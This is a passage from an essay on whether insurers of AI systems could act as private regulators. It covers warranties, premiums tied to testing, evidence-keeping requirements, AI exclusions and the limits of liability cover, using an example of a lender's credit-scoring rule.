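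A performance warranty could give the supplier the financial backing to promise more to the lender, but its value depends on what the parties agree to measure. If the insurer pays only when overall accuracy falls below 95 per cent, Rule 14 could treat a small group of applicants unfairly for months without triggering a payment.

### Will insurers act as private regulators?

An insurer that can check whether a system has been tested could charge the careful lender £25,000 and the careless one £175,000. A £30,000 testing programme would then save £150,000 in premiums, so the lender would have a reason to demand the tests from its supplier. Fire insurance provides a precedent. In 1894, US insurers funded a laboratory to test electrical equipment. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, and its safety mark spread well beyond the policies those insurers sold.

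Insurers could also make faults easier to see by requiring companies to keep records. Insurance Intel's *ISO Makes AI Excludable* argues that claims are hard to investigate when companies do not preserve logs, prompts and model versions, and that successful insurers will set a standard for keeping this evidence. An insurer could require the detailed log entry described earlier as a condition of cover. It might also notice that six lenders with the same supplier had reported similar complaints, a pattern that no single lender could see.

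Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, sees insurance as a way to speed up the use of AI and proposes four policy measures to develop the US market. Insurance could plausibly have this effect if it gives cautious companies confidence, but faster adoption is less attractive if cheap policies let a lender stop worrying about a system it has never tested.

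The opposing view is that insurers will find it easier to exclude AI or collect paperwork. If they do not know which precautions prevent losses, they may ask about the ones they already understand. Erin Kenneally reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally's company sells evidence to underwriters and so has a commercial interest in that finding, but it fits the lender's case, since strong passwords would not have exposed Rule 14.

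Certificates could make the problem worse. If a £10,000 management certificate earned the same discount as £30,000 of tests, the lender would buy the certificate and skip the tests. Competition also discourages insurers from asking detailed questions, because a lender can switch to an insurer with a shorter questionnaire.

Insurers may also find it difficult to exclude AI completely. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* notes that a cyber loss usually follows a distinct event, such as a data breach, whereas AI outputs become part of a company's ordinary conduct, including its advice and hiring. If a loan officer relied on both the score and a bank statement, the lender and its insurer could argue for years about whether the refusal arose out of AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal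 that broad exclusions could also make policies less attractive to customers.

There is not yet good evidence that insured deployers have fewer AI failures, so both predictions are uncertain. Insurers are most likely to improve visibility where they explicitly cover AI failures and test the actual system, as Armilla may do through its assessments. Insurers have more influence over the supplier, which needs insurance to win customers, than over a large model provider that can refuse to let them inspect its model.

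Liability insurance and a supplier's indemnity against liability claims pay out only when the lender owes somebody compensation. If the law gives a wrongly refused applicant no claim against the lender, neither the insurer nor the supplier has anything to pay, however generous the policy.
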